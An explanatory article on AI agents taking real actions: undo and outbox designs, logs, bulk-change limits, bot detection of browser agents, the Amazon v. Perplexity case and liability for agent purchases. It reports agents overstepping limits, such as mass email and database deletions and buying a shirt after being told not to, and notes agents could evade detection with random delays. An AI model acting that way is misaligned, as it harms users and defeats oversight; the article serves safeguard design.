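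Holding actions back also lets software check them together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message may reveal the key. The Cordon software keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. It stopped all 45 of the researchers' risky tasks before any harmful effect, compared with 14 for methods based on existing defences.

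Neither system can guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If a task sends an email and then makes a payment, the payment can fail after the email has gone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once, because one agent may already have built on another's change.

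These designs are still mostly found in research. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. For now, most people who connect a chatbot will depend on whatever undo feature the service provides.

### A sent email and an edited file

When a chatbot edits a file in a user's online storage, the storage service controls the file and can keep the earlier version. Restoring that version undoes the chatbot's edit for everyone who opens the file afterwards.

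Sending an email creates a copy on the recipient's mail system, where the sender has no right to delete it. The recipient may have read the message, forwarded it or acted on it. If the chatbot tells a patient to come on Thursday instead of Friday, a second email can correct the mistake, but the patient may already have taken the morning off work.

The "undo send" button in some mail programs works by delaying the message for a few seconds. It cancels an email that hasn't left yet, much like the outbox in Cordon. A company can set a longer delay for its chatbot, perhaps ten minutes for messages that aren't urgent, to give someone a chance to notice a mistake.

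The difference isn't always this clear. Once someone has read or downloaded a shared file, it is like a sent email, because restoring the old version doesn't remove what they learned. Some chat services let users delete a sent message, but this helps only if nobody has seen it.

### Logs and limits on bulk changes

To undo a change, someone has to know what the chatbot changed. For each write, the log should contain the old value, the new value, the key, the service's reply and the result of the final check. It should also record which user request led to the change, so that an administrator can find everything that resulted from a misunderstood instruction. The chatbot shouldn't be able to edit the log, and access to the log should be controlled as carefully as access to the account, since it will contain private data.

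Limits on bulk changes reduce how much has to be corrected after a mistake. Suppose a dentist is ill and the practice asks a chatbot to move 200 appointments, but the chatbot misreads the new date. If the harness moves 20 at a time and has someone check each batch, the practice has to correct only 20. Notifications to patients should wait until after the check. A similar limit would have saved most of the more than 200 emails that Summer Yue's agent deleted.

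The limit has to count affected records, because a single call can change thousands. The PocketOS deletion took one call, so a limit of 20 calls would not have prevented it. For deletions on that scale, the best protection is a service that keeps deleted data for several days and doesn't let the agent erase it permanently during that time.

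## Purchases, the service's consent and who bears a loss

A user who wants to undo a purchase depends on the seller, and sometimes on a bank. The permission the user gave the chatbot does not bind either of them. A shop may refuse to deal with chatbots at all. If a chatbot buys the wrong thing, someone has to bear the loss.

### Why shops keep agents out

A service that issues OAuth tokens has agreed in advance to let other software use its customers' accounts. A browser agent needs no such agreement, and a shop may not notice that software is clicking.

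Shops have good reasons to check whether a visitor is a bot. Criminals use bots to try out stolen passwords and to buy up scarce goods for resale. Sites also want accurate visitor statistics and lower server costs, and some want to charge bots for access, as Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria explain in *FP-Agent* (2026). Large shops have another commercial reason, since an agent may skip the advertisements and recommendations that a person would see. But the checks also stop agents doing legitimate tasks, as they did in ClawBench.

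Wang and colleagues tested whether a site could recognise agents by their browsers or by their behaviour. They built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) and ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The site recorded 418 features of each browser, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 features of behaviour, such as the time between keystrokes. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the visitor.

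The classifier scored 0.82 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed and mistaken identifications, when it used browser features alone. Three of the agents could look identical in those features on the same Mac. The classifier scored above 0.999 with behaviour alone and made no errors with behaviour and browser features combined.

One clue is that ChatGPT Agent pastes text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reports that it is running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude normally fills in a field without pressing any keys, and when told to type, it left less than a thousandth of a second between keystrokes. The students' typing was much slower and less regular. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection, which the researchers tested for comparison, caught only one of the seven agents.

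Despite the classifier's perfect score, a shop that blocked everything it flags might turn away real customers. Only about 110 of the test sessions came from people, so the rate of false alarms could plausibly be nearly 3%. At that rate, a shop with a million human visits a day might turn away 27,000 customers. Password managers also fill in fields without keystrokes, so the classifier might flag their users. An agent's developer could also add random delays to make the agent look human.

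Recognising an agent also doesn't tell the shop whether a customer sent it, or whether the shop has any right to refuse it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading court case on that right concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional Assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity got round it with an update within 24 hours. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November.

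Perplexity argued that customers may choose their own helper. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and said that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amazon replied that a site may decide which automated systems enter its customers' accounts, even if a customer has invited them. In its view, the Assistant does far more than a browser, because Perplexity's servers direct what it does in password-protected areas such as the checkout.

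On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop the agent from buying on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August.

The appeal turned on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, which applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the judges analysed a purchase:

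1. Comet, running on the user's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant sends information about the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries it out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

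Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The judges decided that the facts of that case were different and did not overturn it (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. They left open other claims against Perplexity and stressed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the ruling when it concludes that Amazon can't use computer-crime laws against agents that run on a shopper's own machine. The judges' reasoning may not protect cloud agents such as ChatGPT Agent and Manus, because these connect to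 the shop from the AI company's own computers.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling. The Ninth Circuit left it in place on 10 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the August ruling depended on those details.

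The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

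The turn to contract law is awkward for users because they are the ones who accepted Amazon's terms. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users. A shop seems unlikely to sue a shopper, but it could close the shopper's account. Users would do well to read a shop's terms before sending an agent there, and to use the shop's own connector if it has one.

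### Signing the agent's requests

One proposed remedy is for agents to identify themselves. With Web Bot Auth, an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests. The site can check this signature, which is much harder to fake than the browser name sent with a request. Identification would address Amazon's complaint about hidden agents, and a shop could let a known agent compare prices but not check out.

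Signing an agent's requests is voluntary, and an agent that signs them is the easiest to block. The companies that run agents have little reason to sign unless shops offer something in return, such as fewer bot checks. A signature identifies only the agent's operator, so the shop would still need separate evidence that the customer had authorised the purchase.

### Instant Checkout had the shops' consent

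OpenAI avoided the consent problem with Instant Checkout, which let people buy from participating sellers inside ChatGPT. It launched in September 2025 with Etsy sellers in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would follow soon.

Shopify's president said on 3 March 2026 that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. That month OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout and concentrated on helping people find and compare products. A spokesperson said that checkout was "transitioning to apps", The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT* reports. Shoppers would pay in a retailer's app within ChatGPT or on the retailer's website.

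The feature could take a payment, so it would have worked in a demonstration. With so few sellers, though, low sales are only weak evidence of whether people trust a chatbot to buy things. Some evidence does point to weak demand. TechRound reports that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't complete their purchases there. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that under 1% of people who saw the button went on to buy, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. That figure comes from a trade newsletter and deserves some caution.

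The app model gives shops more control but also more work. In March 2026, Instacart was the only company whose ChatGPT app supported direct checkout, according to the same newsletter.

### One purchase from request to receipt

Suppose a user's dentist recommends an electric toothbrush, and the user asks a chatbot to buy that model for no more than €80, including delivery. The purchase has five stages:

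1. **Mandate.** The user states what the chatbot may buy and the limits. "Buy this model for up to €80" is a mandate to buy, while "find me a good price" isn't.
2. **Offer.** The shop returns the exact product, the total price, the delivery date and the terms for returns. Here the total is €74.
3. **Authorisation.** The user approves the offer, or the software checks that it falls within the mandate. The card issuer then decides whether to allow the charge, and usually reserves the money.
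4. **Settlement.** The money moves from the card issuer to the shop's bank, often a day or more later.
5. **Receipt.** The shop confirms the order, and the chatbot compares the confirmation with the mandate.

The word "authorisation" is confusing because it covers two different decisions at the third stage. The card issuer checks the card and the available money, and looks for signs of fraud. It normally doesn't know that the user asked for a toothbrush, so its approval is no evidence that the chatbot bought the right thing.

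Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to connect these stages. The launch version defined three digitally signed records. An intent mandate holds the user's request and limits, a cart mandate holds the exact items and price, and a payment mandate shows payment companies that an agent took part. If the user is present for the purchase, they sign the cart mandate. Otherwise, they sign the intent mandate beforehand, and the agent may buy within the limits it sets. Changing a signed record invalidates its signature.

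The records could show that the user set an €80 limit and that the shop offered the toothbrush for €74. They would be much less useful if the chatbot had misunderstood which model the dentist recommended and the user had signed for the wrong one.

### When every record is accurate

In August 2026 the researcher Aashis Luitel described a harder case in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

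This can happen because the user may have approved an access token weeks earlier that permits checkout. The token still works when the user asks the chatbot only to search, and the retailer never sees that instruction.

Luitel proposes that the AI company turn the user's request into a signed list of limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", which the user would approve and the agent would carry. The retailer and the payment service could then check each action against the list. This would prevent the shirt purchase if the retailer refused any order without a signed list permitting it, but not if it still accepted the old token.

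The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

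Even with a complete chain, someone still has to apply a contract or a law to decide who repays the $30. The chain could prove that the agent broke its instructions, but the retailer sent what it was asked for and the payment service charged the right amount.

### Financial actions in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's own Finances feature only reads account data, but some plugins now let users carry out transactions such as trading assets. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* separates the process into steps so that completing one doesn't imply the next:

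1. The user installs the plugin and connects an account, which doesn't authorise any transaction.
2. The user reviews the permissions that the financial provider requests.
3. The user confirms each transaction in a screen that the provider controls. A saved app permission can't replace this confirmation.
4. The user checks the provider's result or receipt.

The third step is the most valuable safeguard, because the provider can show the details of the request it actually received. But a user who has confirmed those details on the provider's own screen will find it hard to argue that they never authorised the transaction.

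OpenAI warns that neither an approval nor a message from ChatGPT proves that the provider completed the transaction. The provider may reject a trade after the user confirms it. If the result is unclear, the user should check the account before asking ChatGPT to try again.

These actions are available to adults with US-registered ChatGPT accounts, though availability varies by provider and plan. OpenAI doesn't guarantee a transaction's final cost or its completion.

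### Who repays a wrong purchase

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union wrote their main consumer payment rules before AI agents existed. The rules are fairly clear about theft and undelivered goods, but not about an agent that exceeds its instructions.

| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | At most $50 on a credit card. On a debit card, the customer's share can rise if they report it late | Usually at most €50, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
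| The goods never arrived | A credit card holder can dispute the charge as a billing error | The seller must deliver or, if it still fails to, refund the money |
| The user changed their mind | No general federal right to return an online purchase | 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, with exceptions such as hotel bookings for set dates |
| The agent bought something the user hadn't allowed | Unsettled | Unsettled, though the right to withdraw may still help |

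In the US, the limit on a credit cardholder's liability applies only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A card issuer could argue that a user who stored a card with a shopping agent gave it apparent authority, whatever the user told it to do that day. The debit card rules also generally don't protect a customer who gave someone else the means to use the account, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

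Both sets of rules refer to another person using the account, but the Ninth Circuit has called an agent a tool. A bank could use the same reasoning to treat the user as having made the payment personally. This is only a possible argument, because the judges limited their ruling to hacking law. Still, the reasoning that lets people choose their own shopping agent could also leave them responsible for what it buys.

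EU law gives the user a somewhat better starting point. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a bank's record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. A saved instruction telling the agent not to buy would therefore be useful evidence. The bank might answer that the user consented through the agent, or was grossly negligent in giving it the card details. The user has a much weaker case if they approved the amount and the recipient in the bank's app, as EU rules often require for online payments.

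US federal law accepts that software can form a binding contract, as long as its action is legally attributable to the person it binds. This rule covers an order for a toothbrush the user asked for, but it doesn't settle whether the user is bound by an order for a shirt they had told the agent not to buy.

Recovering the money from the AI company may be difficult because consumer terms for AI products typically limit its liability. Unfair terms don't bind consumers in the EU, but a court may have to decide whether a particular limit is unfair. New EU product liability rules apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so a wrong purchase would not normally qualify.

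Cancelling the order or returning the goods is usually the quickest remedy, and nobody has to decide who was at fault. If the seller refuses, the user should contact the card issuer promptly, because deadlines apply, and keep the original instruction and the receipt. Companies have less protection, since many of these rules cover only consumers. Before connecting a business account, a company should get the bank and the chatbot's supplier to agree in writing who bears the loss if a payment goes against the company's instructions.
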